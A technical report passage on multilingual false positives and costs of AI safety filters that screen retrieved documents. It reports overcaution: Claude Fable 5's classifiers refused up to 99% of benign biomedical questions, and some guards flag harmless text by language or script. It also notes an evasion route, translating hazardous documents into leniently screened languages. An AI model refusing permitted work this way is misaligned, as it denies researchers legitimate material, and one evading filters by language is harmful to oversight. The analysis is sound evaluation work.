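Long inputs are a further problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on them, and that training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much. They got better results from a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average over all tokens, so that pages of harmless text cannot dilute a short harmful passage. Anyone using a probe on scientific papers would need a similar design and would have to test it on whole papers.

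### Why escalation can rise in new languages

A probe takes little compute, but it can do well on easy multilingual tests and still escalate too much. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The probes did very well when the harmless prompts were on unrelated subjects, but much worse in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

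The first two columns of figures are Balani and Panda's results for the model Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives an estimate of how many harmless look-alikes the probe would escalate at 90% recall, assuming that the harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Language | AUROC, unrelated harmless prompts | AUROC, look-alikes | Look-alikes escalated at 90% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
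| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1% |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 10% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 21% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 56% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 86% |

Few web pages resemble a weapons request, but legitimate papers on toxins and viruses often do. If such look-alikes made up a third of retrieved Swahili documents, and the probe escalated 1% of the rest, the escalation rate would be about 19%, close to the 20% in the worked example. English has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. At an escalation rate of 30%, the example's average cost would be 16 units, so screening may cost far more for research assistants than for general chat.

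The escalation rate can also fall in a new language because the cheap check misses more harmful prompts. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that harmful prompts tend to get lower scores in lower-resource languages. With one threshold for every language, the check then escalates fewer of them, so a low screening bill can be a sign of poor recall. They instead set a separate threshold for each language, and one or two harmful and harmless examples were often enough to improve accuracy.

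Balani and Panda object that Aziz and colleagues used only plainly harmless prompts for comparison, and that this made the probes look better than they are. The two groups disagree about how well models represent harm in these languages, but both results matter for cost. A new threshold can restore recall, and the overlap between the scores of harmful documents and harmless look-alikes then determines how many harmless documents go to the costly check.

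Training on more languages may not remove the overlap. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that retraining a probe on ten languages instead of English alone lowered average AUROC across four model families by only 0.006. One family improved and three got worse.

A larger first-stage model may make less harmful errors. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translated users' requests and tested 19 models that approve or block an agent's actions. Only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had significant losses of recall, while open models of 12 to 30 billion mostly blocked more harmless actions. In a first stage, extra false alarms only use more compute. But a model of that size already needs a lot of compute for a first check, and the study did not translate the material the guards judged.

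If no cheap check works in a language, the developer can send all documents in that language straight to the costly one. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) recommends something similar for a small moderation model that is weakest on long and multilingual text. In the worked example, sending a tenth of traffic straight to the costly check averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 units. That is more than twice the 2.9 of staged screening but still about a seventh of the cost of running the costly check on everything. This approach makes sense only if the costly check is reliable in that language.

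### Replacing an English term list

The first check that takes the least compute is a search for listed words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one to filter biology out of a model's training data. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, then searched every training document for those terms. In the main training set, 91.58% of documents contained fewer than two terms and needed no further review. The rest went to ModernBERT, a small classifier that they had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

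They also tried the term list alone on the data for the final phase of training. It removed 9.36% of those documents, compared with 4.96% when the classifier checked the flagged ones, so the classifier kept almost half of the documents that the list alone would have removed.

This filter screened documents, so it is more like a retrieval hazard filter than a prompt check is. It ran once, in bulk, and took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per processor-hour, the run would cost $7,200 for roughly 550 billion tokens, or 1.3 cents per million. The small general-purpose model in the 40-document bill costs 30 cents per million. A live filter would run less efficiently, because requests arrive unevenly and users are waiting.

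An English term list doesn't work in most other languages. A Korean thesis would contain few or none of the listed terms, so the filter would clear the thesis without having checked it. A developer should therefore identify a document's language first, and clear the document for having no matches only if the list applies to that language.

Translating the list helps only up to a point. Turkish expresses "of the pathogens" in one word, *patojenlerin*, so the filter has to match stems instead of whole words. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words. A translator may also choose the dictionary term where scientists use a loanword or an abbreviation. Latin species names, gene symbols and chemical formulas often appear unchanged in papers in other languages, so a list of these would give some coverage at almost no cost. Extracting a new list from native documents would be better but requires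 a collection of dual-use papers in each language.

A small multilingual classifier could replace the list. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a classifier with about half a billion parameters on 13 languages and designed it to work in 100. They started from XLM-R, a model already trained on text in 100 languages. To choose the 13, they translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages, grouped the languages by how similarly XLM-R represented the translations, and picked one or two well-resourced languages from each of eight groups. Safety training in Hindi, for example, is meant to improve results in Marathi too.

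Bansal and Mishra report results as F1, a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 100. The classifier averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 lower-resource languages that were not in its safety training. Training directly on a language helped little. In Assamese, a model trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. They also say that the classifier runs more than ten times faster than large safety models.

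These results are encouraging about the cost of labelling, but they do not establish an escalation rate. Most of the tests used machine translations of English prompts, and the non-English training data was machine-translated too. On a benchmark other researchers wrote to reflect local cultures, the larger version scored only 56.8. The tests covered general prompt safety, including hate speech and self-harm, so the scores are little evidence of whether the classifier can distinguish a routine virology paper from a dangerous one.

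Long documents would raise the escalation rate. XLM-R reads at most 512 tokens at once, so a 10,000-token paper needs 39 half-overlapping windows. If each window had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, about 32% of harmless papers would reach the costly check. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring windows share text, but a developer should still set the threshold using whole documents.

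### Storing verdicts

A search provider can screen a page when adding it to its index, before anyone asks for it, or the filter can screen a document on first retrieval and keep the result. Either way, the filter must be able to recognise the document later. It can do this with a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Identical files have the same hash, and any change almost certainly produces a different one. The filter computes the hash of each document it receives, looks it up, and runs the classifiers only if it finds no stored verdict.

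Ignoring the small cost of the lookup, the average cost per retrieval is

average cost = (1 − *H*) × screening cost

where *H* is the hit rate, the share of retrievals with a valid stored verdict. Hit rates should be highest for popular, stable, public documents, such as well-known journal articles and official guidance. They are probably lower for a dissertation in a lower-resource language, which may have one reader a year. Suppose the hit rate is 60% in the languages already covered and 10% in the new ones. The staged costs of 2 and 11 units fall to 0.8 and 9.9, and the overall average falls from 2.9 to 1.7. The new languages, with a tenth of the traffic, then account for 58% of the bill.

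Screening at indexing time removes the delay even for the first reader, which matters most for slow scans, but the provider also pays to screen pages that nobody opens. Screening a billion English documents of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $4.8 million with the single classifier in the 40-document bill, or about $130,000 at the rate estimated for O'Brien and colleagues' filter. If users only ever open 1% of the documents, screening each one when it is first retrieved would cut either figure by 99%. A reasonable compromise is to run the cheap check on every document at indexing time and the expensive one only on flagged documents that someone retrieves.

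A new advertisement or visitor count changes a page's hash even when the article is the same, which lowers the hit rate. Hashing only the extracted text avoids this, but it is safe only if the model receives exactly that text and not the original page with its images. Some systems match near-identical pages instead, but someone could then add a dangerous paragraph to an approved page without changing its verdict. Storing verdicts by web address is even less secure, because a site can show one version to the indexing software and another to the assistant.

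Private files never enter a public index, so the filter has to screen uploads, emails and internal reports when the user opens them. If customers shared the stored verdicts, an unusually fast result could reveal that another customer already has the file. A developer can keep a separate store for each customer, but this lowers the hit rate.

An exchange classifier assesses the user's request together with the document's text, so the developer cannot reuse its result for another user with a different request. A stored score for the document alone can still serve as the cheap first check. Storing a score instead of a yes or no also lets the developer change the threshold, or set a looser one for users in a verified access programme, without screening anything again.

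A revised policy or a retrained classifier makes old verdicts unreliable, so the developer should record which versions of the policy and classifier produced each verdict. Rescreening is cheaper if the developer has kept the intermediate results. For a 16-page English scan at the earlier prices, keeping the recognised text reduces the cost of a second screening from 3.3 cents to 0.5 cents. Some classifiers first convert text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then run a small scoring layer on it. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a moderation system used by the Singapore government, reports speeds of about 250 tokens per second for the embedding step and 15,000 for the scoring layer. With stored embeddings, a developer could retrain the scoring layer and then rescore old documents about sixty times faster than if it had to embed them again, as long as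 the embeddings preserve the distinctions needed to apply the new policy.

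## Measuring false positives language by language

Hazardous documents are so rare that even a filter with a very low false positive rate can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose an assistant's users retrieve a million documents, 10 of them hazardous, and the filter catches 9 of those 10. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 500 harmless documents, so roughly one flag in 57 is correct. If the rate is 2%, it flags about 20,000 harmless documents, and roughly one flag in 2,200 is correct.

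The lower rate is the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes it as the share of harmless queries refused over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Like Anthropic's escalation rate, it is an average over conversations in all languages, so one language could have a much higher rate.

### False flags across a whole task

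Each document an assistant opens is another chance for a false flag. If the false positive rate per document is *f*, a task that uses *n* harmless documents has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of at least one false flag, the same formula as for slow documents with *f* in place of *p*. With 40 documents, about 2% of tasks get at least one false flag when *f* is 0.05%, 33% when it is 1%, and 87% when it is 5%. To keep the share of affected tasks below 5%, *f* must be below about 0.13%.

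A few documents in a language the filter covers badly can cause most of the false flags. If a task retrieves 40 English documents, each with a 0.05% chance of being falsely flagged, 2% of tasks will have a false flag. If four of the 40 are instead in a language with a 5% rate, the share rises to 20%.

The formula holds only if errors are independent, but documents in one task usually share a subject. A filter may wrongly flag several of a toxicologist's papers in an afternoon and none of a historian's. This clustering lowers the share of tasks with at least one false flag, but not the average number of false flags per task, which is *n* × *f*, or 0.4 at a 1% rate and 2 at a 5% rate.

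Because hazardous documents are rare, nearly every flag is false, and the share of documents flagged is almost the same as the false positive rate. In the million-document example, a filter with a 2% false positive rate flags 2.0009% of all documents. A developer can therefore get a rough rate for each language from ordinary logs, without labelling anything. However, differences between languages in these logs may reflect subject matter. If Portuguese-speaking users ask more questions about pesticides, Portuguese documents will attract more flags even if the filter handles the language perfectly. Separating the effects of language and subject requires testing the filter on the same content in each language.

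### HaloGuard's error rates

*HaloGuard 1.0*, released in July 2026, reports its classifier's errors on user prompts by language group. The results below cover both versions of the classifier, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. A missed prompt is a harmful one that the classifier passed.

| Language group | False positives, 0.8B | Missed, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Missed, 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
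| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The developers compare the smaller model's results with an English false positive rate of 4.3% and conclude that every other group does much worse. But the 4.3% is an average over seven English benchmarks, and the English rate on the same test as the other languages was 22.1%. Compared with that rate, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Arabic-script group are within a point of English instead of about five times worse, and the European and Semitic group does better than English. Only the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have a clear problem, with about three times the English rate.

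The test set is almost certainly PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark of about 29,000 prompts with model outputs in 17 languages, built mainly from checked machine translations of English prompts. Weighting each language group by its number of PolyGuardPrompts languages reproduces the reported average false positive rates exactly, 23.9% for the smaller model and 19.2% for the larger. The developers call the breakdown an internal evaluation and find it reassuring that its average F1 agrees with their PolyGuardPrompts score, but if the two tests are the same, that agreement is not an independent check. "Indic" would then mean only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" only Thai, because PolyGuardPrompts contains no other language from either group. HaloGuard's false positive rates for Bengali, Tamil or Vietnamese could be quite different.

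Even the English figure is hard to interpret. The smaller model had an F1 of 95.9 on WildGuardTest but only 87.1 on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa identify WildGuardTest, an English set, as the source of PolyGuardPrompts. Different labels or thresholds may explain some of the gap. Safety benchmarks also include many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a filter with these rates would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary web pages. The comparison between languages is more useful than the absolute rates.

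### Does training data explain the gap?

HaloGuard's developers attribute the high rates to thin training data. They argue that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples, partly because the translation models refused more of them, so the classifier learned a poorly placed boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. This explanation fits the finding that a larger model trained on the same data had the same two weak groups, but it does not fit the developers' own account of the training data. The last column below divides each group's share of the training data by its number of languages.

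| Language group | Harmful share of the group's examples | Share of all data per language |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 45.4% | 37.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 1.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 1.4% |

The two weak groups have larger harmful shares than the other non-English groups in the table, and about as much data per language as the European group, which did best. Hindi and Thai may differ from their groups' averages. If they do not, the cause must be something these counts do not measure, such as translation quality or the underlying model's proficiency in each language before safety training.

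There is better evidence that the composition of training data can cause false positives. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adding translated harmless examples reduced the problem. *IndicGuard* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes a classifier trained on Indic safety data, whose F1 on user prompts was 0.881 across all its languages and 0.891 in English. Similar F1 scores do not prove that the false positive rates were equal, but a gap in those rates as large as HaloGuard's would probably have made the F1 scores differ more.

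Filters also differ in which kind of error they tend to make. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on prompts in ten African languages, with labels from native speakers. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other specialised classifiers tended to flag harmless ones. Closed general-purpose models made fewer errors of both kinds. A developer who knows only that a filter is "weaker" in Hausa therefore cannot tell whether it will withhold legitimate papers from Hausa speakers or let hazardous ones through. Many published comparisons do not give enough information to tell. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, for example, report that Llama Guard 4's F1 on prompts fell from 75.8 in English to 56.3 in five other languages, but give no false positive rates by language.

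Research on models' own refusals, rather than separate filters, also shows the risk of assuming a cause. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. They used a statistical model to separate a prompt's general difficulty from any extra difficulty it had in a particular language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in that extra difficulty, although a few severe mistranslations produced extreme results. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was most likely to give an unsafe answer in English. The amount of text available in a language is therefore a poor substitute for testing the filter in that language.

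### Translating only the user's request

HaloGuard's test changed the language of the text being judged, whereas LinguaGuardBench changes only the language of the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used this October 2026 benchmark to study 19 agent guards. It contains 1,220 recorded steps from agent tasks, 868 of them harmless, with the request translated into five languages. To measure how much each guard's verdicts vary at random, Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran a placebo version in which only the spacing differed. One guard, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo.

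The table gives some of the false positive rates in English and the change, in percentage points, for requests in other languages. A dash means the guard was not run in that language.

| Guard | English rate | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
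| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.0 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8% | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some mid-sized guards blocked up to 5 percentage points more harmless steps, while the frontier guards' rates changed by about a point at most. Small changes in points can be large relative increases. With a German request, TS-Guard's rate rose from 7.1% to 10.7%, an increase of about half. ShieldAgent blocked fewer harmless steps in every other language, with no significant loss of recall, so changing the language can also make a poorly calibrated guard less strict. Its rates aren't comparable with the others' because it judges the whole record up to a step, while the labels apply to single steps.

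Gemini's perfect stability is weak evidence of its ability in Amharic. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran it again without the user's request, it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons on the original wording, because it was judging the agent's record and ignoring the request. A retrieval hazard filter can't ignore an Amharic document it has to judge, so it would probably show larger shifts than the small ones in this study.

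The errors were also concentrated in a few requests. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps for one hotel request, but 92% after the request was translated into Turkish. The 1,220 steps came from only 58 instructions, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow as a result. A test of documents could have the same weakness if most of its papers came from a few journals.

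### A test with papers published in two languages

Machine translation is the easiest way to put the same content into two languages, but it can give misleading results. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) evaluated a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The service flagged 1.3% of harmless English messages and 0.8% of harmless messages translated from English into Ukrainian, but 4.3% of those generated directly in Ukrainian. The 4.3% figure comes from only seven false flags, all on harmless messages written to closely imitate harmful ones. The set generated in Ukrainian contained 36 such imitations and the translated set only 12, which explains part of the difference. Still, a developer who tested only the translations would have seen no sign of the higher rate.

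Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, argue that translation often loses expressions and cultural meanings that matter for judging safety. They generated test cases from local regulations, directly in 13 language settings. Human annotators agreed with the resulting labels 81.6% of the time. With that much disagreement about what is harmful, a difference of two or three points between languages would be hard to trust.

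Scientific papers published in two languages avoid most of these problems. Many Brazilian journals, for example, publish articles in both Portuguese and English, and the World Health Organization issues guidance in several languages. People who know the subject usually do the translations. The test needs no hazardous material, so a university or a journal could run it safely.

A specialist checks the English version of each paper and removes papers that contain hazardous detail. That judgment applies to both versions, so the second needs no separate label, but someone who knows the second language should confirm that neither version is missing a section. The sample should include ordinary papers and harmless papers on toxins and pathogens, with results reported separately because the filter may treat the two groups very differently. The tester then runs both versions through the complete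 filter, using the same text extraction, windows and threshold as in normal use, and records the scores and verdicts.

Suppose the results for 1,000 papers are as follows.

| | Portuguese version flagged | Portuguese version passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| English version flagged | 6 | 4 |
| English version passed | 24 | 966 |

The false positive rate is 1% in English and 3% in Portuguese. Only the 28 papers that received different verdicts in the two languages matter for the comparison. If language made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to be flagged in either language, and the chance of a split as uneven as 24 to 4 would be less than 1 in 5,000. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Tuzhykov applied to 238 pairs of English and Ukrainian messages. The service was right only in English on 4 pairs and only in Ukrainian on 7. Chance alone would produce a split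 at least that uneven 55% of the time, so those pairs gave no sign of a difference.

The filter's randomness also needs to be measured. In Tuzhykov's study, 3.2% of cases received a different decision in at least one of three identical runs. Running the English papers twice, and once more with altered spacing, would show how many decisions change for reasons unrelated to language.

The same papers can also test file formats. If the tester runs each one through the filter as a web page, a PDF and a scan, any difference between the web page and the scan comes from the format. Scanning both language versions shows whether the language and format problems compound, which might happen if character recognition misreads accented Portuguese letters more often than plain English ones.

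The method does not measure recall, since every paper is harmless. Translated papers may also follow English phrasing more closely than papers written for local readers, so the tester should add some that appeared only in the other language, matched by subject. For languages such as Amharic, where bilingual journals are scarce, the tester may have to rely mostly on local theses and agricultural bulletins. Because these documents lack paired translations, the tester needs more of them and someone who can check that they are harmless.

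### How many papers a test needs

As a rule of thumb, if a filter flags none of *n* harmless documents, the tester can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless documents without a flag, and ruling out a rate above 0.05% takes about 6,000. Tuzhykov used a slightly more cautious formula and found that the rate could still be as high as 3.2% after a test with no false flags among about 115 harmless messages. At that rate, 73% of 40-document tasks would contain a false flag.

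Estimating a false positive rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 papers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% in one language and 3% in another, a tester needs about 765 separate papers in each language, or about 550 bilingual papers if the verdicts differ as often as in the example. Using bilingual papers would cut the specialist's work by almost two-thirds, from about 1,530 papers to 550.

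Papers from the same journal share subjects, templates and file layouts, so they provide less information than independent ones. With *m* papers from each journal and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the effective sample size is

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If results for papers in the same journal have a correlation of 0.05, a thousand papers drawn from 50 journals count as about 510 independent papers. Adding journals therefore helps more than adding papers from the same journals. The tester should also count papers rather than windows, because windows from the same paper are correlated too.

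The more languages a tester compares with English, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to differ by chance. With 20 languages and the usual 5% significance level, that probability is 64% if none actually differs. The tester can set a stricter level for each language, or repeat the test on new papers for any language whose first result looks bad.

Compute will cost far less than finding, matching and checking the papers. At the prices used in the 40-document bill, classifying 6,000 English papers costs about $29, and classifying the same papers in a language that needs 2.5 times as many tokens costs about $86.

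### Setting a threshold for each language

If the filter flags 3% of harmless Portuguese papers and 1% of English ones, the developer can raise the threshold for Portuguese until the rates match. This also requires only harmless papers. The developer scores 1,000 of them in Portuguese and sets the threshold so that the filter flags only the ten highest-scoring papers. The true rate is then probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, so the developer should check it on papers that were not used to set the threshold.

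Research on general text classification supports a separate threshold for each language. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a threshold on 1,000 American English items to guarantee a given accuracy, but the guarantee did not carry over reliably to other languages. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting thresholds for each language and never on pooled data. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) cites a news and sentiment classifier that met its 90% target on average with one pooled threshold but reached only 77.5% for Somali. Separate thresholds fixed this with 100 to 200 labelled examples per language.

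Two hundred examples are too few for a retrieval hazard filter. A 90% target allows about twenty errors in a sample that size. With a target false positive rate of 1%, only two of 200 harmless papers should score above the threshold, so a single unusual paper could shift the threshold a long way.

A developer can estimate how much recall a higher threshold costs by assuming, as in the earlier estimates for probes, that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the filter has recall *r* at a false positive rate of *f*, its recall at a new rate *f*′ is

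new recall = Φ(*z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*) + *z*(*f*′))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *z* is the reverse calculation. HaloGuard's smaller model caught 94.2% of harmful Hindi prompts while flagging 68.5% of harmless ones. By this formula, raising the Hindi threshold until the false positive rate fell to the English 22.1% would cut recall to about 63%. For Thai, recall would fall from 91.3% to about 61%. In English, the model caught 99.7% at that same false positive rate. A new threshold would thus replace most of the unfair flags with a large hole in the filter.

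The next table applies the same assumption to the probe that Balani and Panda tested on machine-translated prompts. The harmless prompts in that test resembled harmful ones.

| Language | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| French | 97% | 87% |
| Mandarin | 82% | 59% |
| Hindi | 67% | 41% |
| Swahili | 30% | 11% |
| Amharic | 8% | 2% |

A strict threshold is workable in French, but in Amharic it would make the filter miss nearly everything. For Amharic, the developer would do better to use a different classifier, translate the document first, or send it straight to the more expensive check. For systems that refer uncertain cases to people, *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* similarly advises responding to a high referral rate in one language by collecting training data rather than lowering the standard.

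Lowering a filter's threshold sometimes catches more harmful messages without adding false positives. In Tuzhykov's English test for gambling-related harm, every harmful message had a higher risk score than every harmless one, yet the service's rule for acting on the scores missed 14.4% of the harmful messages. A lower threshold would have caught them all without any false positives. Developers should therefore compare the scores of harmful and harmless messages in each language before deciding whether to adjust the threshold or retrain the classifier.

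Separate thresholds also depend on identifying the language correctly, which *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* notes is harder for lower-resource languages. A full paper provides more text than a chat message, but it may mix languages. A Korean thesis often opens with an English abstract, and a filter that identified the language from the first page would apply the English threshold to the Korean chapters. Identifying the language of each window avoids this. However, someone could still translate a hazardous document into the language with the most lenient threshold, so raising the threshold sharply in one language weakens the filter for documents originally written in any other.

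## False positives on legitimate scientific material

A filter can flag a harmless paper, even one written in English, because its subject, organisms and methods also appear in dangerous work. Most of the evidence comes from filters on user requests. Some of those tests used requests that contained a published abstract or a data file, so their results are more relevant to document screening.

### Why technical text is hard to judge

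Research meant to protect people often requires handling the hazard itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine from it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Papers from such projects name dangerous organisms, describe how to grow or purify them, and report how toxic the products are, in much the same words that a paper with a harmful aim would use.

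Harmless text sometimes looks more alarming than harmful text. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives two example tasks for an AI agent, both of which involve producing a protein in the laboratory. One names a cobra toxin and asks for molecules that bind to it, as antivenom researchers do. The other asks for help producing a toxic protein, but the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by analysing the attached data file.

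A culture method from a vaccine paper works equally well for anyone who reads it, so the paper's stated purpose is little help in deciding whether to block it. A filter that has only the text must either block the paper for both vaccine researchers and would-be attackers or allow it for both.

The term "false positive" is ambiguous because whether a flag is a mistake depends on the developer's policy. If the policy restricts virology, a flag on a vaccine paper is correct, but a vaccine researcher still loses a source. A low false positive rate can mean that a filter makes few mistakes, or that its policy restricts so much that few flags count as mistakes.

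### Claude Fable 5, a deliberately broad filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This switch is called a fallback. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons topics, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research. It chose to launch early with an overly broad filter rather than wait for a precise one.

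According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable's safeguards check everything the model reads, including web search results, files and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Fable is therefore a clear public example of a retrieval hazard filter in a commercial product. Anthropic gives no separate rate for blocks caused by retrieved text.

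At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is another average over all users, and it includes the cybersecurity checks.

Independent testers found much higher rates on scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing company Vals AI gave it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. Opus therefore correctly answered blocked questions amounting to 37.6% of the set, so the classifiers blocked at least that share.

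Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. In July they sent the model questions from eight biomedical benchmarks, one per request, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. The table lists the six benchmarks with substantial refusals.

| Benchmark | Material | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
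| MedQA | Medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about a published abstract | 200 of 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist examination questions | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 32 of 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA | Questions about images of diseased tissue | 71 of 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Symptom lists from rare-disease cases | 1,115 of 1,122 | 99.4% |

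On the text benchmarks, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the same questions. Hardly any of this material could help anyone build a weapon, so nearly all the refusals were false positives from the reader's point of view.

PubMedQA is the most useful of these tests for estimating errors on documents because its task resembles what an assistant does when it opens an abstract and extracts a finding. Each prompt contained the text of a published biomedical abstract and a question that the model had to answer from that text alone, such as whether health records can identify women who had major depression in pregnancy. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error around the 20.0% false positive rate is about 2.5 percentage points. If each abstract had an independent 20% chance of a false flag, two thirds of tasks with five abstracts would include at least one, and so would 89% of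 tasks with ten.

The comparison with document screening is imperfect because the classifier judged the abstract together with a question, and Fable's answer may have triggered some refusals. On the text version of MedXpertQA, 12.8% of the refused responses already contained substantial reasoning when they were blocked. Okonkwo and colleagues also ran each question only once.

### Which subjects the filter blocked

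On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the preclinical part of the examination, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, compared with 45.1% of the answered questions. These shares correspond to refusal rates of about 30% for preclinical questions and 3% for clinical ones. The other three models all answered most of the refused questions correctly, so the questions were not unusually hard. If the same pattern holds for documents, a paper on how a receptor works is more likely to be flagged than a report of a clinical trial, even when neither contains anything dangerous.

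The RareBench refusals are harder to explain. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for ten likely diagnoses. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that the opening instruction, which described the model as a clinical decision system, had caused the refusals, so they reran the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt. Fable refused 1,011 of them again. Refusal rates ranged from 99.7% in a collection of mostly inherited metabolic disorders to 48.8% in one with many cases of adult autoimmune disease. The paper presents these rates as results from the first prompt, but the underlying counts add up to 1,115 cases and 1,011 refusals, which are the totals for the second.

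Results varied even among cases of the same disease. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, Fable answered two and refused one. A scientist who was refused would have had trouble working out why.

### The August revision and later versions

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules for restricted and permitted content to describe harmless uses in more detail, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests across its products, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected the largest improvements in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

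Okonkwo and colleagues tested the filter before this change. If the 85% reduction applied equally to all material, the PubMedQA rate would fall from 20% to 3%, and about 26% of tasks with ten abstracts would still include a false flag. But the reduction was probably uneven. For example, if virology caused 10% of the original fallbacks and virologists saw no improvement, all other biology fallbacks would have fallen by about 94%, and virology would make up two thirds of those that remained.

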